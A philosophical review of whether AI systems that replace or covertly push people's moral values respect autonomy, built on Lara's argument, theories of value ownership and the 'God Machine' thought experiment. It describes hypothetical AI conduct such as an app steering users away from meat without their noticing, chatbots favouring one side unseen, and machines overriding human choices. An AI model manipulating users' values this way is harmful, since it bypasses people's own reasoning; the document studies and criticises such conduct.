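# Respecting user autonomy when AI systems replace or push moral values

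## What does it mean for an AI system to replace or push a person's moral values?

Moral enhancement is any attempt to improve a person's moral judgement, motives or conduct. Most of it is old and familiar, such as parents teaching children not to hit, priests preaching, and novelists trying to make readers feel for strangers. Since about 2000, philosophers have argued over newer means, first drugs and brain stimulation and more recently artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI proposals would replace the person's moral judgement, so that the machine makes the moral decision and the person carries it out. Others are designed to push the person towards one moral view or choice while leaving them free to refuse. Francisco Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argued that neither properly respects the person's autonomy, because the person's own values do not settle the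 result in either case.

That complaint is older than the AI proposals and comes from the debate on drugs and brain stimulation, where the worry is easier to see.

### The debate on drugs and brain stimulation

*Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) sets out a deliberately favourable case. A man called Smith can take a pill that weakens an emotion which gets in the way of good motives, such as a strong aversion to a racial group or an impulse towards violence. The pill has no other effects, and Smith takes it freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas argued that this would probably be permissible. Other philosophers, chiefly Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, went further, arguing that humanity urgently needs research into such methods. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) describes these positions as the two main strands of the debate and lists the candidate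 methods: the hormone oxytocin to increase trust and generosity, changes to serotonin levels to reduce aggression, and magnetic or electrical stimulation of the brain. The scientific evidence was thin. Stimulating certain brain regions does shift people's judgements about fairness and harm, but the experiments were so contrived that nobody could tell what effects it would have outside the laboratory.

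Moral bioenhancement still drew many objections. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and sorted their arguments into six groups. One group concerned the means of improvement, and another concerned the individual's freedom, identity and autonomy.

The bioethicist John Harris objected on grounds of autonomy that people whose biology inclines them to do right would lose the "freedom to fall", the possibility of choosing wrongly. Lara does not rely on this objection. Someone whose conscience rules out cruelty would consider fewer options than a cruel person but is no less free. Lara does adopt another complaint from the debate, that the person plays no part in the change and becomes a "passive recipient" of it.

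Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, distinguish passive interventions, which work without any psychological effort from the person, from active ones, which require that effort. Their example of a passive intervention is deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain stop the tremor of Parkinson's disease whatever the patient thinks or does. Their example of an active one is cognitive behavioural therapy for anger. Because the therapy works slowly and through the patient's own effort, a patient who starts to feel that she is losing a spontaneity she values can stop, or can keep some changes and refuse others. Brain stimulation does not allow this gradual choice. The patient may also not notice its effects, and so cannot accept or reject them. One Parkinson's patient, a man of 62, became euphoric after the operation, started a relationship with a married woman and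 took out mortgages on several houses. He denied that his personality had changed while the stimulation was on, but admitted that his judgement had suffered when it was off.

Researchers disagree about how much this proves. Focquaert and Schermer think that informed consent and good counselling, before and after, could make passive methods acceptable. Earp and colleagues are not sure that bypassing reasoning sets drugs apart, since parents often instil values in small children first and explain the reasons later, if ever. Lara is stricter, arguing that even with consent, an intervention that works directly on moral emotions leaves the person's reasoning out of the process. Lara grants that a pill might one day help a selfish person see others more clearly and still leave the deliberation to that person, but thinks such fine-tuning of emotions is far off.

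### Autonomy in two parts

Autonomy here means self-government. By Lara's definition, an autonomous person must identify with the values behind an action, and with the judgements that follow from those values, after giving them some rational consideration. The person must also have enough confidence, resolve and self-control to act on them. Identifying with a value means accepting it as one's own on reflection, though philosophers disagree about what that requires.

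Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to stop eating meat. If she stops because her new flatmates have, and never asks herself whether she agrees with them, she falls short on the first part of the definition. If she thinks it through and concludes that she ought to stop, but still eats bacon every Saturday, she falls short on the second. The definition does not require her to reconsider the question at every meal. Lara allows that people can rely on experience and simple, well-justified rules for ordinary choices, and expects them to do the harder deliberation when they face dilemmas and new situations.

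Lara regards autonomy as so central to well-being and to being a person that an intervention which reduces it does not count as moral enhancement, however well the person behaves afterwards. Focquaert and Schermer also hold that better behaviour alone is not moral enhancement, but for a different reason. On their view, a treatment that made psychopaths behave better by making them more fearful would be mere behaviour control unless it also improved their grasp of moral reasons.

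### Four designs for one decision

AI seemed to avoid the problem, because a computer program need not touch anyone's brain. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) sorts the proposals by how much they leave to the user, as does Lara (2021). Here is how each kind would treat Ruth.

- A machine that decides applies the moral theory its designer chose, concludes that Ruth must stop eating meat, and leaves her only to comply. In the version that Lara and Deckers call direct, a brain implant might control her behaviour, and in the indirect version she could still buy a steak but would face a penalty for it.
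- A system that pushes starts from its designer's aim that people should give up meat, so it puts the vegetarian dishes first and shows Ruth a photograph of a calf just as she reaches for the beef. She remains free to order the beef.
- A value-based adviser has Ruth rank her values, finds that she puts animal suffering above taste and family custom, works out what follows and recommends that she stop. She can reject the advice or change the ranking, but she need not follow the steps that lead from one to the other.
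- A Socratic assistant asks Ruth for her own answer first and then tests it, asking perhaps what she knows about how farmers keep the animals, and whether her defence of eating pigs would also cover eating dogs. It recommends no answer, and the judgement she ends with is one she has had to argue for.

All four kinds have advocates, or have at least been discussed in the literature. The philosopher Eric Dietrich wanted ethical robots to succeed humanity, while James Gips imagined machines that would override or correct human decisions. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin sketched companion robots that would foster attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Savulescu proposed advisers of the third kind with Hannah Maslen and with Alberto Giubilini. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, quotes Giubilini and Savulescu's example of an adviser that would tell users who care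 about animal welfare which eggs to buy. Lara and Deckers proposed the fourth kind themselves.

These designs were hypothetical when first proposed. In 2021 Lara was still guessing at how engineers might adapt IBM's debating system, Project Debater, and the early language model GPT-3 to ask Socratic questions. Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement, but added that people can get moral advice from ChatGPT even though it was not designed for that. People now take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots, which do not belong to any one of the four kinds. In a single evening Ruth could ask a chatbot for a verdict, then for advice based on her own priorities, then for hard questions, and its answers could favor one side throughout without her noticing.

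### The argument in four lines

Lara argues that autonomy "may not be sufficiently respected" in either of the first two designs because the subject's values "are not the determining factor". The reasoning can be broken into the following steps.

1. A moral judgement is autonomous only if the person's own values, which the person has reflected on and accepts, determine it.
2. When a machine replaces the person's judgement, the values that its designer gave it determine the judgement.
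3. When a system pushes the person, the aim of whoever set the direction of the push determines the judgement.
4. So neither replacement nor pushing respects the person's autonomy.

Much of the argument depends on what "determine" means. The natural test is whether the judgement would have changed if the person's reflected values had been different. Suppose the designer of the deciding machine happens to agree with Ruth that the suffering of animals outweighs the pleasure of eating them. The verdict fits her values perfectly, but the machine would have given the same verdict if she had believed the opposite, so her values did not determine it. On this reading, the second premise is close to a description of what replacement is. The third premise is a bolder claim, because a push only makes one answer more likely. Lara supports it by pointing out that such pushes exploit mental shortcuts and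 so bypass deliberation.

For the same reason, the third premise does not cover every nudge. A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Some nudges make people stop and think, and Lara does not object to those. A message suggesting that Ruth wait a day before deciding is a nudge, but it does not push her towards either answer. Lara's example is a proposal by Michał Klincewicz for robots that would coach people in Stoic habits, such as not fretting over what they cannot control, so that emotion interferes less with their reasoning.

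### The source requirement and the participation requirement

Lara's standard contains two requirements, though Lara does not name them separately and moves from one to the other without saying so. The first premise expresses the source requirement, that the person's own values, and not those of a designer or machine, must determine the judgement. The value-based adviser should meet this requirement, because Ruth supplies the ranking and a different ranking would bring different advice. Lara still rejects the adviser because, once Ruth has entered her values, she can only accept or refuse what comes out. This objection rests on the participation requirement, that the person must take part in the reasoning that leads to the judgement.

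Lara says that even values which emerge from a fully participatory process would not be distinctly the person's if some framework of the designer's had heavily directed it. Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, describes how that could happen. An enhancer who wants more altruism finds that certain ways of reasoning tend to produce altruists, and trains people in them for that purpose. Similarly, Ruth might participate fully, answering every question her assistant asks and reasoning carefully for an hour, when the designer had chosen those questions because they reliably lead people to become vegetarians.

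Schaefer had in effect already separated the two demands, in an argument against programmes that would bring a large part of a society round to the enhancer's moral views. Schaefer objects that such programmes make people's own reasoning more or less obsolete, and also that they replace the individual's will with the enhancer's. To show that the second harm is distinct, Schaefer imagines a woman, Alex, who punches Ben because she dislikes him, and then a case where she punches him because a third person, Carlos, is operating a mind-control device. Outside forces lie behind both punches, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing, but only in the second case has someone else's will taken over. Schaefer suggests that a belief that comes from reasoning is better than one that comes from nature, and that either is better than one that comes from another person's will.

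Whether participation is part of autonomy is less settled than Lara's article suggests. In their earlier paper, Lara and Deckers said that the user of a value-based adviser does not lose autonomy at any stage. They did call the user's role too passive, but their concern was that the user's moral skills would not improve much. By 2021 Lara was treating the same passivity as a shortfall in autonomy. Berber finds that the adviser fully respects autonomy and discusses the possible loss of skill separately. A reader can therefore accept all four lines of the argument against replacing and pushing and still approve of the adviser, because rejecting it on grounds of autonomy also requires accepting the participation requirement.

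The source requirement also has a gap. Ruth's concern for animals came from somewhere, perhaps a childhood on a farm or a documentary edited to shock viewers, and so did her fondness for roast lamb. Without a way to tell which of these count as her own values, we can't say whether a judgement meets the requirement.

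## What makes a moral value a person's own?

Most of the tests philosophers now use descend from work by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions cover whether the desires and values that move a person are her own. When Ruth ate bacon on Saturday, her self-control failed, which is a matter of competency. Whether her concern for animals is really hers, given that the farm or the documentary led to it, is a question of authenticity. John Christman, who wrote the entry and devised one of the tests, also says the conditions must be loose enough for most healthy adults to have basic autonomy, the kind that gives people a claim to run their own lives.

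### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a steak. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular first-order desire to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but no second-order volition to act on it.

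Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and he sides with the wish to stay clean. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he did not want to act on. The "wanton" has the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. For Frankfurt, a person's free will lies in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions", as quoted in Pomona College's notes on the article.

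The article was about free will, but other philosophers adopted it as a theory of autonomy, and Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, notes that Frankfurt later extended it to autonomy himself. The core idea hardly changed, and Frankfurt (2005) still described people as noticing what they feel, approving or disapproving of it, and wanting to stay as they are or to be different. On this test, Ruth's concern for animals is her own if she wants it to determine what she eats. Smith's aversion to a racial group, which he took the pill to weaken, was not his own in this sense, because he wanted it to stop motivating him.

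Gary Watson raised the standard objection to Frankfurt's view in 1975. A second-order volition is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own any more than a first-order desire does. If it needs a third-order desire to support it, that desire needs a fourth-order one, and the series never ends. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted the idea had been "terribly obscure".

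Frankfurt's better answer, in "Identification and Wholeheartedness", is to compare making a commitment with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures and gets the same total when she checks it could go on checking for ever. She stops once she is confident that further checks would give the same result, and stopping there isn't arbitrary. Similarly, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. She may still be mistaken, as may anyone who stops deliberating.

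This deals with the regress fairly well but does not address manipulation. If a hypnotist had altered how the woman adds, every check would give her the same wrong total and leave her just as confident. A hypnotist who implanted a moral value could likewise implant wholehearted approval of it. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, holding that if a person identifies with her desires, it does not matter what caused them.

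Wholeheartedness is also a demanding standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports Edwina Barvosa-Carter's objection that people who inherit conflicting traditions may never be free of ambivalence. Ruth, whose family cooked roast lamb every Easter, might care about animals for the rest of her life and always feel some regret, but it would be odd to conclude that the concern isn't hers.

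### Reflection without interference

In "Autonomy and Behavior Control" (1976), Dworkin tried to account for cases like the hypnotist by making autonomy depend on two conditions. The first is authenticity, by which he meant that the person identifies with her desires and values after critical reflection. The second is procedural independence, which Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, explains as requiring that no influence has made this identification "in some way alien to the individual". A person who approves of a value because a hypnotist made her approve of it meets the first condition but not the second.

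On Dworkin's account, someone who reflects freely and decides to live under the rules of a monastery or an army can be autonomous in doing so. Dworkin did not require what philosophers call substantive independence, the stronger condition that a person's desires and plans themselves be free of outside constraint.

It is hard to say which influences procedural independence excludes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, and points out that anyone who relies on the condition has to spell these out. Every child goes through social conditioning, and the list gives no way to tell which kinds are unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) objects more generally that a list of forbidden influences does not explain why those influences threaten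 self-government and others do not. Theories of manipulation try to explain this. Even without an explanation, the condition can be applied in clear cases such as hypnosis, and it correctly locates the fault in what happened to the person's reflection.

By 1988 Dworkin had dropped the identification test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* give part of the reason, which is that "identification" has two meanings and the test fails on both. Identifying with a desire might mean only acknowledging that one has it, but then even the unwilling addict identifies with his craving, so the test is too weak. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strong, because people have plenty of faults that they don't approve of but that are authentically theirs. For example, a man's vanity is still his own even if he knows he is vain and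 wishes he weren't.

Dworkin's replacement defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. An autonomous person must be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire, but she can answer either way. Dworkin also thought of autonomy as a feature of a person's life over time more than of single acts. The change removes the ambiguity, but it leaves open whether a particular value is a person's own. Ruth might have the full capacity and still hold a moral conviction that she has never examined and would reject if she did.

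### Learning where a value came from

Christman's test still focuses on particular values but also considers their history. In the version he defends in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, a trait or value is a person's own if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on it with knowledge of how she came to have it. Alienation here means more than doubt. She would feel the value as an external constraint, be moved by it only half-heartedly, and want to reject it and resist its effects. To be autonomous, she must also be able to change any trait she feels alienated from. The unwilling addict cannot do this, so he is not autonomous, however clearly he sees his situation.

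In one of Christman's two examples, a woman devoted to a revolutionary movement discovers that she is devoted only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she had suppressed from memory. If the discovery would make her disavow the cause, her devotion was not autonomous. In the other, a man thinks his upbringing was too strict but accepts the character it gave him. His character is still his own, because the test concerns his attitude to the trait in light of its history, and he need not approve of that history.

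Non-alienation requires less than wholehearted approval, since a person can view her inner conflicts with irony without being alienated from them. But it requires more than acknowledgement, since she can admit that a trait is part of her and still want to be rid of it. Christman therefore avoids both sides of the dilemma that made Dworkin give up identification.

This test requires only hypothetical reflection, which some readers find too undemanding. *The Politics of Persons*, a review of Christman's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that someone could live in "the deepest dogmatic slumber", never asking what a good life is, and still count as fully autonomous because she would have been content with the answer if she had asked. The review adds that other people could then decide on her behalf that she would have been content, which is hard to reconcile with Christman's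 insistence that people should speak for themselves.

Christman takes seriously the harm that requiring more reflection could do. In one of the chapter's examples, a woman comes down to breakfast and tells her partner of many years that she has been re-examining the value of their relationship. Even if she says she is more committed than ever, the partner may be shaken. Constant self-examination can similarly damage a person's own commitments. Reflection can also be wrong. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude reflects on his passion for his cousin and persuades himself that it is friendly concern. These examples are good reasons not to require constant self-scrutiny, but we could still ask for some actual reflection on values that govern serious choices.

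A harder objection is that the person who judges the history is a product of it. The revolutionary might learn about the kidnapping and thank her captors for opening her eyes. Christman answers that the imagined reflection must not itself depend on anything that guarantees its result. The reflection would not count if torture kept the person from considering other ideas, if drugs prevented her from concentrating, or if her schooling left almost no room for questions. This condition excludes the extreme cases, but it would still allow an influence that makes a person only somewhat more likely to approve of what it did to her, because such an influence doesn't guarantee her approval.

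### Nobody chooses their first values

All of these tests use some of a person's attitudes to judge her other attitudes, but the ones used for judging must also have come from somewhere. A three-year-old who learns to share her toys has no earlier moral outlook from which to accept or reject the lesson. When she later reflects on it, she uses standards that grew partly out of that lesson and others like it. If a value is a person's own only when she endorsed it on the basis of attitudes that were already her own, she could never have acquired a first attitude of her own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *ab initio* problem (Latin for "from the beginning").

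In a 2005 essay, Robert Noggle treats the question of how a person's first values can be their own as a paradox of self-creation. He answers that the self has to start with something. The attitudes a small child acquires do not displace an earlier self, because there isn't one yet. As those attitudes settle into a stable outlook, they come to make up the self that later does the choosing, so they can be authentic without anyone having chosen them.

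The alternative is to accept the paradox and conclude that nobody governs herself. Incompatibilists about autonomy come close to this, holding that a person's motives lack her authority whenever events outside her control fully determine them. On this view, brainwashing is just a more obvious example of what ordinary causes do all the time. The position is coherent, but if the world is deterministic, it implies that a loving upbringing and torture both produce motives that lack the person's authority. It therefore can't help anyone tell a better influence from a worse one.

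Noggle's answer seems right as far as it goes. It implies, for Lara's source requirement, that a value can come from someone else and still be a person's own. Otherwise no one would have any values of their own on which to base a judgement.

### Being able to see good reasons

Some philosophers, including Susan Wolf, think the earlier tests use the wrong criterion for ownership. On a reasons-responsive account, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the thinking that produces them, can respond to a wide enough range of the reasons for and against what she does. Reasoning well from her own starting points is not enough. Suppose a man grows up believing that the people across the river do not feel pain. He treats them in a way that is perfectly consistent with his beliefs, and he approves of his conduct on reflection. He still fails the reasons-responsive test if no evidence or argument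 could get him to see their suffering as a reason.

Knutzen defends this kind of account with an argument from responsibility. An autonomous person is responsible for her choices in a strong sense, so she can earn credit or criticism for them and others have reason not to interfere. The tests that Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman proposed show only that a choice expresses who she is. A small child's choices may express who he is, but we still overrule him because he can't yet appreciate the reasons for and against what he wants to do. Knutzen compares people who pass those tests but cannot recognise good reasons to blindfolded players throwing darts at a target.

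One worry is that this test will impose the morality of whoever decides which reasons are good. If people are autonomous only when they see what is truly valuable, those who live in ways the theorist dislikes may not count as autonomous. Knutzen replies by distinguishing direct from indirect constraints. A direct constraint limits what a person may choose, as if Adam and Eve were autonomous only so long as they left the fruit alone. An indirect constraint applies only to what lies behind the choice. Adam and Eve must be able to appreciate the reasons for and against eating the fruit, but they can be autonomous whether or not they eat it.

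The reply answers the crude form of the charge, since no particular value is compulsory. But an assessor still has to decide whether someone who sees nothing wrong with factory farming cannot see the reasons against it or has weighed them and disagrees, and the assessor's own moral views are bound to affect that decision. This risk is smallest when the test covers general abilities, such as following an argument, imagining another person's position and changing one's mind on new evidence.

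### Ties to other people

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the observation that people learn from others how to govern themselves. A girl whose parents mock every opinion she offers, for example, may never come to trust her own judgement. In one version, developed by Paul Benson and others, self-respect and self-trust are part of what makes a point of view a person's own. In another, associated with Marina Oshana, autonomy depends on a person's actual standing among others, so someone whose husband or employer can order her about at will lacks autonomy, whatever she thinks of the arrangement. Christman disagrees. He holds that freedom from such control helps people act on their autonomy but is not part of it.

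*A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) discusses Thomas Hill's deferential wife, the case that divides these philosophers most clearly. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to live this way. Dworkin's view implies that she can be autonomous, because she freely chose her subservience. Benson and Andrea Westlund think her autonomy is still defective.

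Critics say this amounts to disapproval of a way of life. If the wife is not autonomous, then perhaps nuns, soldiers and members of strict religious communities are not either, and others may feel entitled to discount what they say about their own lives. Christman raises this objection on behalf of people with traditional or authoritarian values who want a hearing. Westlund's account can answer it because it allows deference, as long as the person is prepared to answer for herself when others ask for her reasons. A nun who can explain to a sceptical sister why she took her vows would count as autonomous, but a wife who can only repeat that her husband knows best would not. Christman's own answer to the hard cases is that many victims of real oppression would fail the procedural tests anyway, because their circumstances never allowed them to reflect.

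### Four routes to one belief

Suppose that Ruth now believes eating meat is wrong and acts on that belief. She might have arrived at it in several ways.

- For six months her meal-planning app, whose designer wanted users to give up meat, put the vegetarian dishes first and showed her a calf whenever she lingered over the beef. She never noticed the pattern. Later she thought about her new conviction and was glad of it.
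- A friend argued that her reasons for not eating dogs applied equally to pigs. She spent weeks looking for a flaw, found none and changed her mind.
- Her parents were vegetarians, and she absorbed the belief before she was old enough to question it. As an adult she approves of it.
- A religious teacher she reveres forbids meat. She accepts this because he says so, could not give his reasons, and is content to leave them to him.

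The belief is the same each time, so any difference between the verdicts must come from how she acquired it or how she holds it. Dworkin's 1988 test has no row in the table because it assesses people rather than single values. "Yes" means the belief is her own.

| Test | Unnoticed push, later endorsed | Conversion by good arguments | Absorbed in childhood | Willing deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
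| **Frankfurt:** she wants the value to move her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Dworkin (1976):** she identifies with it, and nothing interfered with her reflection | No, if the push also shaped her later approval | Yes | Yes, unless her upbringing crippled her reflection | Yes, if nobody manipulated her into deferring |
| **Christman:** learning its history would not alienate her from it | Only if she would keep the belief after learning what the app did | Yes | Usually yes | Yes, unless learning how she came to defer would make her reject it |
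| **Reasons-responsive:** she can recognise and act on the reasons for and against it | Yes, if she can weigh them now | Yes | Yes, if she can weigh them now | Doubtful, as she responds to reasons for trusting him and not to reasons about meat |
| **Relational:** her ties to others support her own judgement | Disputed: yes if self-trust is enough, no if the designer's hidden power over her counts against it | Yes | Yes, if her parents also taught her to trust her own judgement | No for Benson; yes for Westlund if she can answer for it |

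Conversion passes every test. The friend changed Ruth's mind, and may well have meant to, but she could inspect everything that moved her. Frankfurt's row is "yes" for all four stories because his test doesn't depend on the belief's history, and Ruth approves of her belief in each story.

The push is harder to settle. For Dworkin, it matters whether the app affected only Ruth's feelings about meat or also how she later assessed them. Six months of calf photographs could easily have done both, and Ruth can't tell whether they did. For Christman, she resembles the man with the strict upbringing. The belief is hers if she would resent the trick but still be glad to have stopped eating animals, but not if she would feel that someone had planted it in her. We can't settle the case by Christman's test until we know which reaction she would have.

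The doubt about deference in the reasons-responsive row depends on which reasons Ruth must respond to. She may have excellent reasons to trust her teacher, such as his long record of wise advice, and she may be ready to stop trusting him if he turns out to be a fraud. People trust their doctors on the same basis without losing their autonomy. But her belief about meat doesn't respond to reasons about meat, because she would have believed the opposite if her teacher had taught it. Knutzen's version requires only the capacity to appreciate the relevant reasons, and Ruth may keep that capacity while choosing not to use it.

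### What matters when the influence is an AI system

Some of these disputes can stay open. Whether a chatbot respects a person's autonomy probably doesn't depend on how many orders of desire the person has. An adult who consults a chatbot can also judge it by the moral outlook she already has, however she acquired it. The problem of first values matters in practice only if the user is a small child, whose outlook the system may be helping to form.

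Frankfurt's test looks too weak for judging hidden pushes on users' values. If Frankfurt is right, no one can object to how a system changed users' values as long as the users are happy with the new ones. But a system that was good enough at changing values would also be good at leaving people content with the change, so it would pass. Dworkin and Christman have the stronger argument here, and Christman's test also suggests telling users exactly what the system did and seeing how many still want the value. The results would need careful interpretation because the system has already influenced the people answering. A further problem is whether Ruth's earlier or later values should take priority.

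The dispute about good reasons matters because it affects who judges whether a person is responding to them. A designer who assumes that anyone still eating meat must be blind to a reason has an excuse to push without limit. The same test restrains the designer if it is used to check whether people can still state and answer the arguments on both sides after months with a system.

Lara's definition of autonomy differs from the older tests on deference. It covers the judgement as well as the values behind it, so Ruth's judgement about meat is not autonomous, because she has given her teacher's ruling no thought of her own. Frankfurt's and Dworkin's tests would both count it as autonomous. The same applies to a user who wholeheartedly hands her moral decisions to a machine she trusts. A critic who thinks she loses autonomy by doing so has to rely on the participation requirement, because Frankfurt's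 and Dworkin's tests don't support that conclusion.

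## Does a machine that decides for the user fail to respect autonomy?

Lara's answer is yes, but the two writers whom Lara cites for replacement were proposing something rather different.

Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, argued that humanity should build morally better machines and then allow itself to die out, which would leave no users for the machines to decide for. On this account, people improve morally by making a "Copernican turn", the realisation that other beings matter just as one matters oneself. Our strong evolved preferences for kin, our own group and mating keep us from completing the turn. A machine without this evolutionary past would complete it instantly, and would know that slavery was wrong as soon as it considered the idea.

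*Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) discusses how to program a robot to behave ethically. Adding up everyone's happiness would require someone to measure happiness and decide how much each person counts, while rules such as "Don't kill" and "Keep your promise" conflict with one another. Gips imagined a philanthropist releasing thousands of robots as moral saints, but suggested that such a robot might serve best as an adviser. Lara and Berber both credit Gips with proposing machines that override or correct human decisions, but the 1991 manuscript contains no such proposal.

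Replacement therefore has few real advocates, and as Berber notes, philosophers often treat it as a thought experiment. It still deserves attention because it no longer requires inventing a special machine. Ruth could do it now by resolving to follow all of her chatbot's advice about meat.

### Control and penalties

Lara and Deckers distinguish two forms of replacement, and each has a different problem. When an implant controls Ruth, her hand puts the steak back whatever she thinks, so the act isn't hers.

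If the machine only penalises Ruth, she can still judge for herself, and the problem is the pressure on her conduct. Laws apply the same kind of pressure, so a defender could ask why a fine from a machine is worse than a tax on beef. Lara and Deckers answer that the system would class every deviation as immoral and might tolerate very little of it. Another difference is that Ruth can campaign against a beef tax on the ground that it rests on a moral mistake, and legislators may listen. If people have set up a system because they think it reasons better than they do, they have no such reason to listen to her.

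### Five objections and a machine that is never wrong

Lara and Deckers make five objections to replacement. We can help identify which are about autonomy by supposing, as Berber does for the sake of argument, that the machine always gets the right moral answer. Any objection that no longer applies under that assumption is about the machine's incompetence.

They begin with the lack of any agreed moral theory to build in. Offering people a choice of machines, one utilitarian and one Kantian, would make matters worse, because people who had surrendered their judgement to different machines could never reach agreement. Copying public opinion doesn't help much either. When MIT researchers asked over two million people how a driverless car should choose between victims, the answers varied significantly between cultures. Progress in AI hasn't solved this problem. The developers of a modern chatbot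 don't have to choose between Kant and Bentham, because they train a model on an enormous amount of writing and then reward some kinds of answer over others. But somebody still decides which answers to reward, and making the model more capable doesn't settle whose morality should guide that decision.

The objection that the machine could make mistakes also still applies. Lara and Deckers worried about programming mistakes and short circuits. A chatbot can fail in more ordinary ways, by misreading a situation or by giving a different verdict when the user rewords the same dilemma.

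Lara and Deckers's claim that computers cannot make moral judgements has aged much less well. They imagined Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday and is now stranded on an island. He finds animals that look like mussels but belong to a species no human has ever seen. As he is about to drop them into boiling water, they say "cook me", and he might be so touched that he changes his mind. Lara and Deckers knew of no computer with any moral sensitivity, and they argued that a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels because it could rely only on parameters that someone had fixed in advance.

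The prediction that a machine would fail to notice anything new was wrong. Any leading chatbot in 2026, given a description of this scene, would pick out the talking as the fact that matters, although no programmer listed talking shellfish as a parameter. Noticing a fact in a written description is easier, however, than noticing it on a beach. People also rate chatbots' moral advice highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans judged advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, though such ratings measure only how good the advice seems.

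The rest of the objection is that a computer may feel nothing. Lara and Deckers think moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, so on their view even a perfect imitation of moral judgement would not be moral judgement. That may be right, but it only affects whether the machine counts as a moral agent. Geoff needs to know whether to take the pot off the fire, and a machine without feelings could tell him correctly.

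One objection is that a machine that decides for users would stop moral progress by fixing moral views as they were when it was built. A machine built in the nineteenth century might have enforced that period's views about slavery and women. Current models are less fixed than this suggests, since developers retrain them and they can produce arguments against widely held views. The danger comes more from people obeying the machine, because if everyone does what it recommends, nobody is left to show by living differently that it is mistaken.

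These four objections are much weaker against the oracle. There would be a correct morality to build into it, it would make no errors, it would not need to feel anything, and later generations would have no mistaken verdicts to overturn.

The objection about moral practice still stands, and Lara and Deckers put it as a dilemma. If people cannot tell right from wrong, they have no sound basis for trusting the machine and must follow it on "blind faith". If they can, handing over their decisions will weaken that ability. Either way, people stop forming moral positions by reasoning, which Lara and Deckers regard as the death of morality.

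The autonomy objection still applies too, because a verdict on meat doesn't become Ruth's own by being correct. Berber reaches much the same conclusion by checking the oracle against three aspects of autonomy. People who choose to use it keep their freedom from coercion. They lose the freedom to choose wrongly, at least while they follow it, and they lose self-direction completely.

### The God Machine

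Losing the freedom to choose wrongly may not matter much. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend a thought experiment designed to show this. In it, a computer called the God Machine monitors every human mind and can alter a mental state within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It changes a person's mind only when they are about to commit murder, torture, rape or something comparably bad. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion.

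Persson and Savulescu use the example of a locked room to argue that this takes away little freedom. Suppose you are sitting in a room and decide to stay there, not knowing that the door is locked. You deliberate exactly as you would have with the door open, so they conclude that you stay freely. Now suppose you wonder whether the door is locked but don't check, because you want to stay in any case. You freely decided not to find out, and it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on what you freely chose not to check. In the same way, someone who would never consider murder refrains from it just as freely with the God Machine running as without it.

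*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) takes the phrase "freedom to fall" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God describes making human beings able to stand but free to fall. Harris holds that freedom occupies the whole space between knowing the good and doing it, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." In reply to the locked room, *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) describes a person who is proud of her passport and reassured by it but happens never to travel, and whose government has secretly cancelled it. Harris also discusses seriously ill people, many of whom hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the God Machine swapped the pills for sugar, a patient who died naturally would never find out, but Harris thinks she would still have lost something important.

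Harris is right that these people have lost something. But if the woman with the useless passport spends the summer at home because she loves her garden, she stays for her own reasons, and the decision is as much hers as it would be with a valid passport. She has lost an option but still controls her decision, and Lara uses "autonomy" only for that control.

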